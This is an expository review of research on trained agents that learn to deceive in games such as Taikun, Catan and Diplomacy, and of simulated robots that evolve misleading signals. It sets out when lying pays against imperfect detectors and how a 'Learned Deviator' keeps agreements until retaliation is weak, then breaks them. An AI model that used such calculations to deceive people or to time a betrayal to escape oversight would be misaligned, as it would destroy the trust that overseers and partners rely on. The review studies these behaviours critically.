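The short paper describes a clearer case of deception. Efstathiou and Lemon give no counts, but they report that the agent often claimed to need wheat and often falsely claimed to need sheep. Together, these claims imply that the agent has no use for rock, which makes the opponent more willing to give it, but the agent needs five. The gain was smaller than in the longer paper, but the training also differed, so it is impossible to tell whether lying was a worse strategy or the agent learned less well.

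### Whether it is reasonable to believe the agent

Efstathiou and Lemon argue that the credulous opponent has a sound reason for its behaviour, even though it gives away what it needs. This matters because a result against a foolish opponent would be of limited interest. If a rival announces that it needs rock, refusing to give it any seems a sensible way to hold it back. To test this, they wrote three opponents that always withhold one resource, whatever the agent does, and trained an agent that makes no claims to play against each one.

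| Opponent | Agent wins | Opponent wins |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its rules and ignores talk | 49.5% | 45.6% |
| Always withholds wheat | 50.0% | 47.9% |
| Always withholds rock | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Always withholds sheep | 62.2% | 35.1% |
| Believes the agent's claims | 59.2% | 39.8% |

An opponent that withholds wheat wins slightly more often than one that follows the original rules, and an opponent that withholds rock wins only slightly less often. Efstathiou and Lemon conclude that boycotting a resource the agent needs can be about as good as the original strategy. (They also mark the agent's 50.0% as a significant improvement on 49.5%, but a difference that small could easily be chance, even with 20,000 games in each condition.)

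These opponents trade at random in the two resources they do not withhold, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the boycott. Random trading is probably a handicap, in which case withholding wheat or rock helps more than the table suggests. A better test would have added the boycott to the original script and changed nothing else.

Even a successful boycott would not justify the credulous opponent's behavior, because that opponent also becomes more generous with the resources the agent has not named. It won 39.8% of its games. It could have won about 45.6% by ignoring the claims, since an agent that gains nothing from talking can do no better than the silent agent did. Believing the agent therefore lowered the opponent's win rate by nearly 6 percentage points and was not a best response. The argument is more convincing for a first meeting, when the opponent cannot know how much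 belief will hurt its results, but a player that kept track of its results would have found out after thousands of games.

Efstathiou gives further reasons why a player might believe such claims. The player might trust the speaker because of earlier dealings, or might assume the speaker is trying to cooperate, as people usually do in conversation. He also points to other competitive games in which programs try to obstruct what they think their rivals want. These reasons plausibly explain why a player would believe the claims, but they do not show that believing them helps the player.

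Efstathiou also wrote a more careful opponent, which compares the move its own rules recommend with the move the credulous script would make. If both moves offer or ask for the same resource, it makes the credulous one. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent's gain from making claims disappeared against this opponent, even though the opponent still took them into account. The agent won 10,137 of 20,000 games (50.7%), while an agent that made no claims won 51.0% when playing the script that ignores talk.

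This suggests that a player can protect itself by checking messages against its own interests rather than ignoring them all. The evidence is not strong, because the careful opponent also takes no action more often, and that alone could affect how many games it wins. A silent agent's results against the same careful opponent would be a better baseline.

### The effect of the experimental design

The experiments on Taikun measure how well an agent exploits a weakness that Efstathiou and Lemon built into its scripted opponent. Against the script that ignores talk, claims cannot help, so an agent that keeps making them only wastes turns. Against the credulous script, claims were likely to help from the start, because Efstathiou and Lemon wrote the rule that makes it offer concessions in response to them.

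The result is still informative because the agent found the weakness with only wins and losses as feedback. It never saw the rule, the opponent's resources or any record of past conversations. Its state did not include its own earlier claims, so it could not tell whether they had already influenced the opponent. An agent that remembered its claims might have gained more. Even so, the agent took only about 10,000 training games to start winning more often than the credulous script, a tenth of the number it needed against the script that ignores talk.

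The size of the gain depends heavily on settings that the researchers chose. In an earlier version, the opponent's weights did not return to their starting values between games, so the effects of claims accumulated. Efstathiou reports that the agent making claims then won 88.7% of 20,000 games, compared with 51.0% without claims, a gain of nearly 38 percentage points. A third of its claims were lies about sheep. The opponent's script was also somewhat weaker in this version, but the agents with and without claims both faced that script, so it cannot account for the difference between them. Efstathiou expected more extreme results if each claim shifted the opponent's weights by much more than 5 points.

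There is therefore little reason to expect gains near 10 points in other games, or against other opponents in this one. Repeating the experiment with steps of, for example, 1, 2, 5 and 10 points would show how the gain changes as the opponent becomes more credulous, which would be more useful than any single figure.

The opponent also never learns. In the 2014 experiments it begins each game with no memory of the last one, so it is as easy to influence after 1.5 million games as in the first. Game theory predicts that the gain from cheap talk will last against such an opponent and shrink against one that adapts, but Taikun tests only the first case. In the longer paper and in *Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues* (2014), some opponents could catch the agent and punish it, but they also followed fixed rules.

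### Honest and dishonest agents in Catan

Efstathiou and Lemon (2015), in *Learning non-cooperative dialogue policies to beat opponent models*, came closer to separating the effect of lying from the effect of talking. They used a two-player version of Catan with five resources. The agent has up to seven offers to collect the three rock and two wheat it needs to build a city. The opponent has an unlimited supply of every resource and only answers yes or no.

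This game has no special claims, because every offer reveals something. The opponent starts with a 50% chance of agreeing to give each resource. When the agent asks for a resource, that chance falls by 8 percentage points, or by 12 if the agent asks for two units. When the agent offers a resource, the opponent treats it as less valuable, and the chance that the opponent will give it rises by 8 points. Efstathiou and Lemon report very similar results with other step sizes.

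They compared three agents:

- A hand-written agent offers resources it does not need in exchange for those it does, and takes no account of how its offers affect the opponent.
- A trained honest agent asks only for rock and wheat and offers only what it has.
- A trained dishonest agent may also ask for things it doesn't need and offer things it doesn't have. If the opponent accepts an offer that the agent cannot honour, the agent refuses to complete the trade.

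The hand-written agent reached its goal in 25.3% of games, the honest agent in 35.8% and the dishonest agent in 36.2%. The "up to 11%" in the paper's abstract is the 10.9-point difference between the dishonest agent and the hand-written one, but the honest agent also beat the hand-written one by 10.5 points. The difference between the two trained agents is 0.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.5, so the experiment gives no clear sign that lying helped.

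The comparison may slightly understate the value of lying. Both agents trained for 3 million games, but the dishonest agent had 41 actions to learn about and the honest agent had 17. The dishonest agent could take all of the honest actions too, so with enough training it could not do worse than the honest agent, and Efstathiou and Lemon think more training might have improved it further.

The honest agent also misled its opponent. It learned to offer wheat or rock that it needed, because the opponent would then value that resource less and give it back more easily. Such an offer is sincere, since the agent has the resource and will trade it, but it gives a false impression of what the agent wants. Efstathiou and Lemon call this legitimate persuasion, but it is deception without lying. Their experiment therefore compares two kinds of deception, and does not show how well an agent would do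 if it learned to trade but not to mislead.

In *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Negotiation Policies* (2016), Efstathiou and Lemon put trained agents into the full four-player game, where an average player wins 25% of the time. The dishonest agent won between 34.2% and 36.35% of games against three bots modified so that its offers could influence them. An agent trained without manipulation won 32.66% against the unmodified bots. The difference is at most 3.7 percentage points, and the two tests used different bots as well as different agents.

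Both agents also played against three bots whose trades imitate those of human players. The dishonest agent won 35.81% of these games and the agent trained without manipulation won 36.32%, a difference small enough to be chance in matches of 10,000 games. These results give no reason to think that manipulation helped, although Efstathiou and Lemon took the dishonest agent's success as evidence that it had manipulated the bots.

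An agent can also improve its results by tracking what its opponent wants. Efstathiou and Lemon (2016), in *Learning Better Trading Dialogue Policies by Inferring Opponent Preferences*, tested this in the two-player game against an opponent that picks a goal at random and accepts or rejects offers accordingly. After 250,000 training games, an agent that kept no record of the opponent's answers reached its goal in 28.1% of games. Recording which resources the opponent accepted raised this to 44.2%, and also recording which it rejected raised it to 52.5%. A more detailed record, which compared the opponent's preferences between pairs of resources, gave only 36.1% after the same amount of training, but 52.4% after 5 million games.

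These experiments show that a negotiating agent can gain a lot by tracking its opponent's answers, which the Taikun agent could not do because its state did not include them. They did not test deception, and their opponent differs too much from the one in Taikun to compare the gains directly. The advantage of tracking answers did not carry over to the full game of Catan. Over 50,000 games against three rule-based bots, the agent that recorded both acceptances and rejections won 25.19%, almost exactly the 25% expected if all four players were equally strong.

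## When deception can be detected or punished

In the trading experiments so far, an agent that misled its opponent risked little more than a wasted turn. If the opponent may notice, the agent has to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. Suppose an attempt to deceive gains g if it goes unnoticed and loses L if the opponent detects it, both compared with staying honest, and let d be the chance of detection. The attempt pays on average when

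(1 − d)g > dL,

or equivalently when d is less than g/(g + L).

If a lie raises the agent's chance of winning by 10 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 when the opponent detects it, the lie helps on average as long as the chance of detection is below 20%. At a 10% chance of detection, the agent's chance of winning rises by 5 points on average (9 − 4), and at 30% it falls by 5 (7 − 12).

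The chance of detection may rise with each lie. If it goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and the stakes stay the same, the first lie gains 5 points on average, the second breaks even and the third loses 5. The agent should probably stop sooner than this suggests, because once it has profited from one lie, it has more to lose if the opponent detects the next.

### A trading partner that may notice

Efstathiou and Lemon tested this in Taikun. They gave the credulous opponent a 10% chance of noticing the agent's first claim to need a resource, rising with each further claim to 100% at the tenth. They call the growth exponential but state only the first and last values, so the calculations below assume even steps of 10 percentage points. An opponent that notices refuses to trade for the rest of the game in one version and wins immediately in the other.

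| Opponent | Training games | Test games | Agent wins | Opponent wins | Claims per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores talk | 1.5 million | 20,000 | 49.5% | 45.555% | none |
| Believes claims, never notices | 1.5 million | 20,000 | 59.17% | 39.755% | 7.8 |
| Stops trading if it notices | 35,000 | 2,000 | 53.2% | 45.15% | 7.7 |
| Wins if it notices | 350,000 | 20,000 | 36.125% | 61.15% | 1.0 |

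When the only penalty for exposure was an end to trading, the agent that could make claims still won 3.7 percentage points more often than the one that could not. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The gain was much larger, 9.67 points, against an opponent that never noticed deception. Some of the difference may come from the much shorter training in the version with exposure, which Efstathiou and Lemon attribute to lack of time.

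The agent made almost as many claims as before, and 96% of them were again true statements about needing wheat or rock. An agent that keeps making claims under this rule is exposed after 3.7 claims on average, so more than half of its 7.7 claims per game must have come after the opponent stopped trading. The agent kept no record of its claims or their effects, so it could not follow the rule for single attempts and stop at the second or third.

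The agent could be careless because the penalty was mild. Once trade ends, both players depend on the same random changes to their resources, and their goals are equally hard to reach. The agent then has a roughly even chance of winning, which is hardly worse than the 49.5% it could expect without claims, and it keeps any sheep it has already taken from the opponent. L in the rule is therefore small, so the agent can profit even if exposure is almost certain.

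In *Learning to manage risks in non-cooperative dialogues*, Efstathiou and Lemon varied the severity of the penalty and the risk of exposure. They report that the agent wins "an additional 4.5% of games" when each claim carries an additional 10% chance of exposure and exposure ends trade. In the abstracts of their two other papers on Taikun, similar phrases refer to the change in margin. The change in margin for the run in the table is close to the reported figure, at 4.1 points.

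### Why the agent lost under the harsher penalty

In the last row of the table, the agent won only 36.125% of its games, not much better than the 32% that random play achieves against the original script. This looks like evidence that a severe penalty makes deception fail. The agent also changed what it said, and all but 11 of its 19,446 claims in 20,000 games were "I really need sheep", which is a plain lie. This is a sensible choice if an agent can risk only one claim, because it makes both resources the agent needs easier to get.

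But exposure accounts for only a minority of the defeats. If the agent told at most one lie per game, about 10% of its lies led to instant defeat, ending just under 10% of all games. The opponent won 61% of all games.

Exposure could explain more if the lies were bunched in a few games. In the most extreme case, the agent would lie repeatedly in those games until the opponent noticed, after an average of 3.7 lies, and would lose about 27% of all games that way. If it played the remaining games as well as the silent agent, it would win about 36% overall, close to the actual result. The totals alone therefore do not rule out bunching.

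The agent's other moves suggest that it had not learned to trade well. It made about 0.7 serious offers per game, compared with 1.9 for the silent agent. It offered wheat, which it needed, for sheep, which it did not, 4,633 times, and the silent agent never did. It rejected only 1.7 of the opponent's offers for every one it accepted, compared with 94 for the silent agent. Even the bunching explanation implies poor learning, because an agent that had learned the effect of the penalty would not keep lying until it lost.

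Undertraining is therefore the most likely cause. Efstathiou and Lemon say that a good strategy should at least match the silent agent's 49.5%, and they expected more training to improve the results.

They also suggest that the agent could lie once at the start and then follow the strategy it had learned when there was no risk. They estimate that it would win about 49% of games, the original 59% minus 10% for exposure. The estimate should be 53%, because a 10% chance of instant defeat takes away a tenth of the agent's wins. The bigger problem is that the 59% came from almost eight claims per game, and a single lie is unlikely to help as much.

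An agent that lies risks its 49.5% chance of winning. By the rule, with d at 10%, a lie that goes unnoticed must add at least 0.1 × 49.5 / 0.9 = 5.5 points to be worthwhile, which is more than half of what eight claims gained when there was no risk. A second claim, at 20%, would have to add nearly 14 points more. On these figures, the best strategy under the harsh penalty is probably to say nothing, or perhaps to lie once.

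Efstathiou later trained the agent on this version for 1.5 million games, and he writes in his thesis abstract that it learned to manipulate even where exposure brought severe penalties. A single lie may therefore help the agent more than its share of the original gain suggests. The 36% result measures how badly a partly trained agent plays and is weak evidence about whether lying helps under a harsh penalty.

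Penalties can also make agents give up too early on behavior that would benefit them. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), agents sign contracts and receive a negative reward for breaking them. Early in training they act at random and break most of the contracts they sign, so they learn never to sign. The researchers had to force them to sign occasionally until they could keep a contract. Similarly, an agent that stops deceiving early in training could have given up before learning to deceive well enough to benefit. An experiment that finds no deception under a penalty, or no benefit from deception, should therefore show that longer training does not change the result.

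### Detectors that make mistakes

The opponent in these experiments reacts to each claim with a fixed probability, whether the claim is true or false, so it does not detect deception in any ordinary sense. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to talk less, but not to be honest when it talks.

A real detector falls somewhere between this and perfect accuracy. Let f be the chance that it wrongly flags an honest message, and suppose that the speaker then suffers the same loss L. Honesty now has an expected cost of fL, so deception pays when

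(1 − d)g > (d − f)L.

In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 points and a loss of 40, a 30% chance of detection was enough to make honesty the better choice. If the detector also flags 15% of honest messages, the expected gain from lying is still 7 points, but the expected punishment that lying adds falls from 12 points to 6, so lying is the better choice again. If the detector flags true and false messages equally often, as in Taikun, lying adds no expected punishment, so no penalty, however severe, gives the speaker a reason to prefer the truth.

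In *Detecting Deception in Non-Cooperative Dialogue*, Vourliotakis, Efstathiou and Rieser (2014) considered a more capable opponent and concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that a smarter adversary "Cannot be Fooled That Easily".

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with messages that people wrote. It uses reinforcement learning to detect deceptive proposals in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before they move. The method had high precision, meaning that most of the messages it flagged were deceptive, while a detector built on a large language model flagged many truthful ones. High precision usually goes with a low f but does not guarantee a high d, since a detector can be precise by flagging only the most obvious cases. Wongkamjan and colleagues propose using their detector to prompt people to question suspicious proposals. This is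 a sensible use for an imperfect detector because, after a false alarm, the honest player only has to answer a question and does not lose the deal.

### Broken agreements in Diplomacy

Diplomacy also makes it possible to test what happens when the other players punish deception. Seven players compete for a majority of the supply centres on a map of Europe. A unit often needs another unit's support to take a province, so players gain by coordinating. They negotiate before each move, then all move at once, and the rules don't require them to keep their agreements.

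Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, started with agents that had learned to play without communication, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They stopped training these agents and added two protocols for making agreements about the next turn. One lets two players agree not to attack each other, and the other lets them agree on the exact moves both will make.

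An agent evaluates a possible agreement by simulating the next turn and estimating each player's chance of winning from the resulting positions. When choosing between sets of exact moves, it looks for the agreement with the largest product of the two players' gains over having no deal. A deal that gains each side 4 points (a product of 16) therefore beats one that gains one side 7 and the other 1 (a product of 7), and the partner is more likely to accept it.

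When all agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not. With only peace agreements, they won up to 56% more often. These figures measure only the benefit of honest talk.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that can break their agreements. A "Simple Deviator" agrees to a deal and then moves as if it had not, more like someone who forgets a promise than someone who lies. A "Conditional Deviator" expects its partner to keep the agreement and looks for the move that gains most from this, exploiting the partner's false belief. Against agents that always keep their word, Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

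To compare this with the results in Taikun, suppose a single deviator plays six honest agents and every game has one winner. Seven identical agents would each win 14.3% of games. A deviator that wins twice as often as each opponent wins 25% of games, and one that wins three times as often wins 33%. The deviator therefore gains 11 to 19 percentage points against opponents that keep trusting it no matter how often it breaks its word.

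### Punishing the deviator

Kramár and colleagues gave the honest agents two ways to respond to broken agreements. One type of agent, the "Binary Negotiator", refuses all further agreements with a player that has broken one. This substantially reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, and sometimes reversed it, but players that broke them could still have an advantage when few others responded this way.

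"Sanctioning Agents" go further and try to make the deviator lose. Normally an agent picks the move that maximises its own estimated chance of winning, V(own). After a breach, a Sanctioning Agent maximises

V(own) − α · V(deviator)

for the rest of the game. The number α sets how much it cares about hurting the deviator, and Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

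Conditional Deviators are easy to deter because they break an agreement whenever they see even a slight advantage, and so provoke punishment early in the game. They would do better to wait. In Diplomacy the partner always discovers a breach, because moves are public, but only after the deviator has gained from it. The deviator keeps the gain g and then suffers the loss L, so a breach is profitable when g > L.

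The "Learned Deviator" keeps all its agreements until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on it acts like a Conditional Deviator. Kramár and colleagues tested various pairs of thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair, and kept the thresholds with which the agent won most.

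| Agent that breaks agreements | Opponents | Its wins compared with an opponent's |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Deviator | Always keep their word | Two to three times as many |
| Conditional Deviator | Mostly Sanctioning Agents | Fewer |
| Learned Deviator, peace agreements | Six Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% more |
| Learned Deviator, exact moves | Six Sanctioning Agents | 1.0% more |

An agent that wins 1.7% more often than its opponents wins about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate over 40,000 games is almost as large as that gain, and picking the best of several settings tends to select ones that did well by chance. Unless the final estimate uses many more games, the remaining advantage could easily be zero.

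The best Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its agreements on exact moves. It waited until late in the game to break one, on average until turn 82 of 101 with peace agreements and turn 93 of 110 with agreements on exact moves. Kramár and colleagues note that people who play Diplomacy sometimes do the same, and so does the enemy in Sobel's 1985 model.

The Learned Deviator won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement. The agent waits until its opponents are weak, and by then it may already be winning, so the breach did not necessarily raise its chance of winning from 14% to 53%.

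A late breach is relatively safe in this experiment because the punishment lasts only until the end of the game. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that agents could meet repeatedly or track each other's reputations. A player that broke an agreement near the end of one game would then face consequences in the next.

### Who pays for punishment

A Sanctioning Agent gives up some of its own chance of winning to hurt the deviator. Suppose its best move would leave it and the deviator with a 20% chance each, while another move would leave it with 17% and the deviator with 10%. With α = 1, the first move scores 0 and the second scores 7 points, so the agent gives up 3 points to take 10 from the deviator. The 13 points they lose go to the other five players, who took no part in the punishment. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent would not face this tradeoff,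 because whatever hurts the deviator helps the punisher.

Each player would therefore prefer that someone else did the punishing. If no one breaks agreements, a Sanctioning Agent never has to act on its threat and loses nothing by making it. Once breaches become common, punishing them does more harm to the agent's own results, and an agent that learned from those results might stop punishing or also start to break agreements itself. Kramár and colleagues examined these incentives and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. The Sanctioning Agents in the main experiments could not change in this way because their inclination to punish was fixed.

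One solution is to have the environment enforce agreements instead of the players. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), pairs of agents agree on how much to reduce methane emissions, with effort set at 0, 0.5 or 1. If an agent's effort falls below the largest commitment it has accepted, the environment deducts a fixed penalty from its reward, and the other agents don't have to give up anything to impose it. The researchers can also set the penalty to zero to test whether agents learn to cooperate when nothing enforces their promises.

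Because the penalty is fixed, an agent that promised 1 receives the same penalty whether it delivers 0.5 or nothing. If delivering nothing saves the agent 3, it should break its promise when the penalty is 2 but not when it is 4. A penalty proportional to the shortfall would give the agent a reason to keep at least part of its promise.

This kind of enforcement covers what players do after they agree, but players can also gain an advantage while negotiating the terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a game in which language models negotiate contracts. In one type of contract, each player promises points in return for its partner's help. On boards where both players depended on each other, players that pressured their partner by invoking a deadline secured an average of 1.3 more points than they promised to give. Part of this gap may come from a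 stronger bargaining position rather than the tactic. A player can apply such pressure without saying anything false, and then neither a lie detector nor a penalty for broken promises would prevent it.

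## Experiments in which both sides learn

A hearer that learns from its rewards can protect itself from deception without a detector or a rule for punishing liars. If acting on a message lowers its reward, training makes it less likely to act on that message again, so each successful lie makes the next less likely to work. The sender's gain can last only if the hearer keeps having a reason to trust the message, such as honest players who also send it.

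### Robots that misled each other about food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, bred simulated robots that searched for food. Ten robots shared a three-metre-square arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each time step it spent at the food and lost one for each time step at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the other robots could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but attracting other robots to the food could lower its score, because only eight robots could feed at once and they sometimes pushed each other away.

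Each robot's behaviour depended on 30 numbers, initially random, that linked its senses to its movement and its light. In each of 500 generations, Floreano and colleagues took the most successful robots from 100 colonies, then recombined and slightly altered their numbers to make the next generation. Selection replaces training here, since it keeps the values that led to good results.

The researchers varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individual robots or the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times, and also bred control colonies whose blue lights did not work.

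In three of the combinations, robots with working lights collected more food than the controls. In one of these, the robots were identical and whole colonies competed. The robots lit up near the food and approached blue light in 12 of the 20 runs. In the other eight they lit up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light.

Colonies of unrelated robots that competed as individuals did worse with lights than without them. In all 20 runs, the robots tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 they still tended to approach blue light. *After 150 years of watching*, a paper on the study of animal behaviour, takes this as a sign that very simple systems can behave deceptively.

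The robots misled members of their own colony, although *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes them as teams misleading their competitors. When whole colonies competed, lights improved results even if the robots in a colony were unrelated.

Every robot both sent and received signals, so the colony's average performance includes the losses of robots that followed a misleading light. The fall in that average therefore does not measure what a deceiver gains. Deceptive signalling presumably spread because robots that kept rivals away from the food did better than robots that attracted them. To measure that gain, a researcher would have to put honest and deceptive robots in the same colony.

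The robots probably approached the light because it had once been informative. In the first generations they lit up at random, but as they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so more of the light came from there. When Floreano and colleagues forced robots to light up at random, the robots evolved to approach blue light. A robot could then draw others away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. The robots slowly adapted to this, and their attraction to blue light fell significantly over the last 200 generations.

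### Why the trust did not disappear

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed this process in more detail, again with unrelated robots that competed as individuals. To measure how much the light revealed, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's field of view from the bluest to the least blue. If the food lies in the quarter with rank q a share p(q) of the time, the information in the light is

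I = (log 4 − H) / log 4, where H = −Σ p(q) log p(q).

I is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in each quarter, and 1 if its rank is always the same. The highest average value that Mitri and colleagues recorded was 0.12, in generation 16. A value of 0.12 would result if the food lay in the bluest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

The robots then began to keep their lights off near food, and the information their lights gave about the food fell steeply until generation 46. Their attraction to the light began to fall later, after generation 36, and continued to fall until about generation 200. Neither the information nor the attraction reached zero. On a scale from −1 (always moves away from blue light) to 1 (always approaches it), average attraction settled at about 0.06, compared with 0.2 in robots whose lights came on at random.

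Mitri and colleagues argue that the two changes slow each other down. When fewer robots follow the light, a robot loses less by revealing the food, so selection for hiding it weakens. In the guessing game with two boxes, the gain from lying also shrinks as fewer hearers believe the sender. If the advantage of deception is very small, selection may not remove the honest senders that random mutation keeps producing.

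In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. The second group kept the light slightly informative, so following it still helped a little. About a third of the robots moved away from blue light, much like the Inverters in Crawford's model.

The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to light and the strength of selection averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. Mitri and colleagues also reduced mutation a hundredfold, starting at generation 250. The robots then lit up near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, but they gathered there in greater numbers, and the light remained as informative as before.

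Most of these robots hid information rather than creating false beliefs. The light still pointed towards food slightly more often than chance, so the robots that followed it were not wrong on average. A robot that lit up elsewhere could mislead them only because others still lit up near the food.

### Honest and deceptive players that look alike

A sender can benefit even from a message that the hearer knows is often false. One case that Li and colleagues study is letters of recommendation. Suppose a third of a professor's students are strong, and an employer hires anyone who is at least as likely to be strong as weak. The employer hires nobody without letters, and a third of the students if the letters are fully honest. If the professor recommends every strong student and half of the weak ones, half of those with letters are strong, so the employer hires all of them, which is two thirds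 of the students.

Weak students benefit because their letters look the same as strong students' letters. The employer cannot do better by ignoring the letters, even if it knows the professor's rule. But the professor has to keep to the rule. An extra letter for a weak student would succeed if the employer did not react, but once the letters are wrong more often than right, the employer stops reading them.

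Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion, and assume that the sender publicly commits to a rule. Li and colleagues build that commitment into a game between two language models, and search for better prompts for both the sender and the receiver. They suggest that repeated play can have a similar effect, because each side learns the other's strategy. That seems plausible only if the sender's training accounts for the trust it will lose in later games.

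The rules of social deduction games make players with different roles look alike. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained agents to play one such game, Rescue the General. Their main version has four blue soldiers, one red and one green. Blue knows the direction of a general and wins by dragging him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two soldiers. Red has to find and shoot him. Green collects wood and has no interest in the general.

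Red can see which team a nearby soldier belongs to, but blue and green cannot, so blue soldiers have to cooperate without knowing who their teammates are. The soldiers can only move and shoot, not talk, so red has to deceive through its actions. Red scores 10 for killing the general, −10 if blue rescues him, and 5 if time runs out.

Aitchison and colleagues gave some red agents a bonus for misleading the others about their role, a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. It starts from the factor by which an action should change an observer's belief in red's true role:

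ρ = π(a | red) / Σ π(a | z) P(z).

Here π(a | z) is the probability that a player with role z would take action a in the same situation, P(z) is the probability the observer gave to that role before the action, and the sum covers all three roles. The bonus is −log ρ, which is positive if the action lowers the observer's probability that the red player is red.

For example, a blue soldier who knows only the team sizes gives each other soldier a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. Suppose a red player would fire a shot 60% of the time in some situation, and green and blue players 10%. The average is 20%, so ρ is 3. A shot raises blue's suspicion from 20% to 60% and gives red a bonus of −1.1. If red instead does something that a blue player would do 60% of the time, and red and green players 10%, ρ is 0.25, suspicion falls to 5% and the bonus is 1.4. If blue is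 already certain that the player is red, ρ is 1 and the bonus is 0 whatever red does.

To calculate this, red needs to estimate what the observers believe and what they think red can see. For example, a shot at the general gives red away only if blue knows that red has found him. A separate network learned to make these estimates during training, using the other agents' predictions as targets, but the trained players did not use it. Aitchison and colleagues rescaled the bonus and added half of it to red's ordinary reward, and the added amount was roughly a quarter of that reward.

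They trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without, for 300 million interactions each. Then they tested each set against opponents from all eight.

| | Red trained without the bonus | Red trained with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's average score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. An improvement of 1.5 on a scale from −10 to 10 is small. If every game had ended in a rescue or a killing, red would have won about 6% of games without the bonus and 14% with it. The real increase in wins could be smaller, since some of the improvement may have come from games that ran out of time.

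Aitchison and colleagues conclude that red made blue's judgements worse than if blue had seen nothing, because they calculate that knowing only the team sizes would give 0.659. However, that baseline lies within both confidence intervals. It may also be too high, because a geometric average over the six players, the kind of average they use, is about 0.45. The judgements also came from the separate network and did not control the blue soldiers, so they show that red's role became harder to infer, but not that the players who had to act on it held false beliefs.

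The change in score is not a deception gain either, because red could behave deceptively in both groups and the bonus only encouraged it to. Without the bonus, red did not learn a deceptive strategy, and the higher score with it suggests that ordinary training had missed a better way to play. Aitchison and colleagues consider it possible that such a strategy is hard to learn.

It is also unclear whether the advantage would last. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive red players but eventually did just as well. Half of the blue teams in the tests had never trained against a red player with the bonus, so some of red's improvement may have come from surprising them. Separate scores against the two kinds of blue team would show how much of the gain remains after blue has adapted.

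The green player also became increasingly deceptive after acting honestly at first, although it never received a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green. If so, red's deception harmed green.

### Negotiators with nothing to believe

The robots' light became informative by accident before any robot could misuse it. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* that signals do not always become informative. Two agents had to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each had private values for the items, and they took turns proposing a division until one accepted or time ran out. If time ran out, both got nothing.

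In some of Cao and colleagues' games, agents saw each other's proposals, which were binding if accepted. In others, they could send strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start. When proposals were hidden, an agent had to accept or reject an offer without seeing it. Some agents cared only about their own reward, while others shared the total. The table gives the average fraction of the best possible joint reward that the agents earned.

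| Channel | Self-interested agents | Agents that share rewards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Symbols only | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Proposals only | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The symbols helped the agents that shared rewards but not the self-interested ones, which mostly repeated a single symbol, an outcome known in game theory as babbling. The self-interested agents could not lie, because a symbol that means nothing to the hearer cannot give it a false belief. In Taikun, by contrast, the researchers had written the meaning of "I really need rock" into the opponent's script.

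Cao and colleagues took their result as a sign that language needs cooperation to emerge. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review, reports similar failures among self-interested agents in other games. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) disagreed in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, arguing that the amount of conflict matters.

In one experiment, a sender and a receiver have targets that lie b degrees apart on a circle. The sender knows its target and sends one symbol. The receiver, which does not know its own target, then picks a point. Each player's loss is the distance from that point to its own target, so both lose 90° on average if the symbol conveys nothing. When b is 0, their interests coincide, and when b is 180°, whatever one gains the other loses.

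Noukhovitch and colleagues trained both players with standard methods at seven values of b. The players learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, but they conveyed less as b grew and almost nothing once it reached about 120°. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's prediction and shows that agents can reach the predicted outcome by learning.

Being able to send messages sometimes hurt the sender. In a version that used numbers instead of symbols, when b was 120° or 150°, the receiver learned to infer its own target almost exactly. The sender's loss was then close to b, whereas sending noise would have kept it to 90°. A learning agent can therefore reveal more than is good for it, even when it has a strong incentive to mislead.

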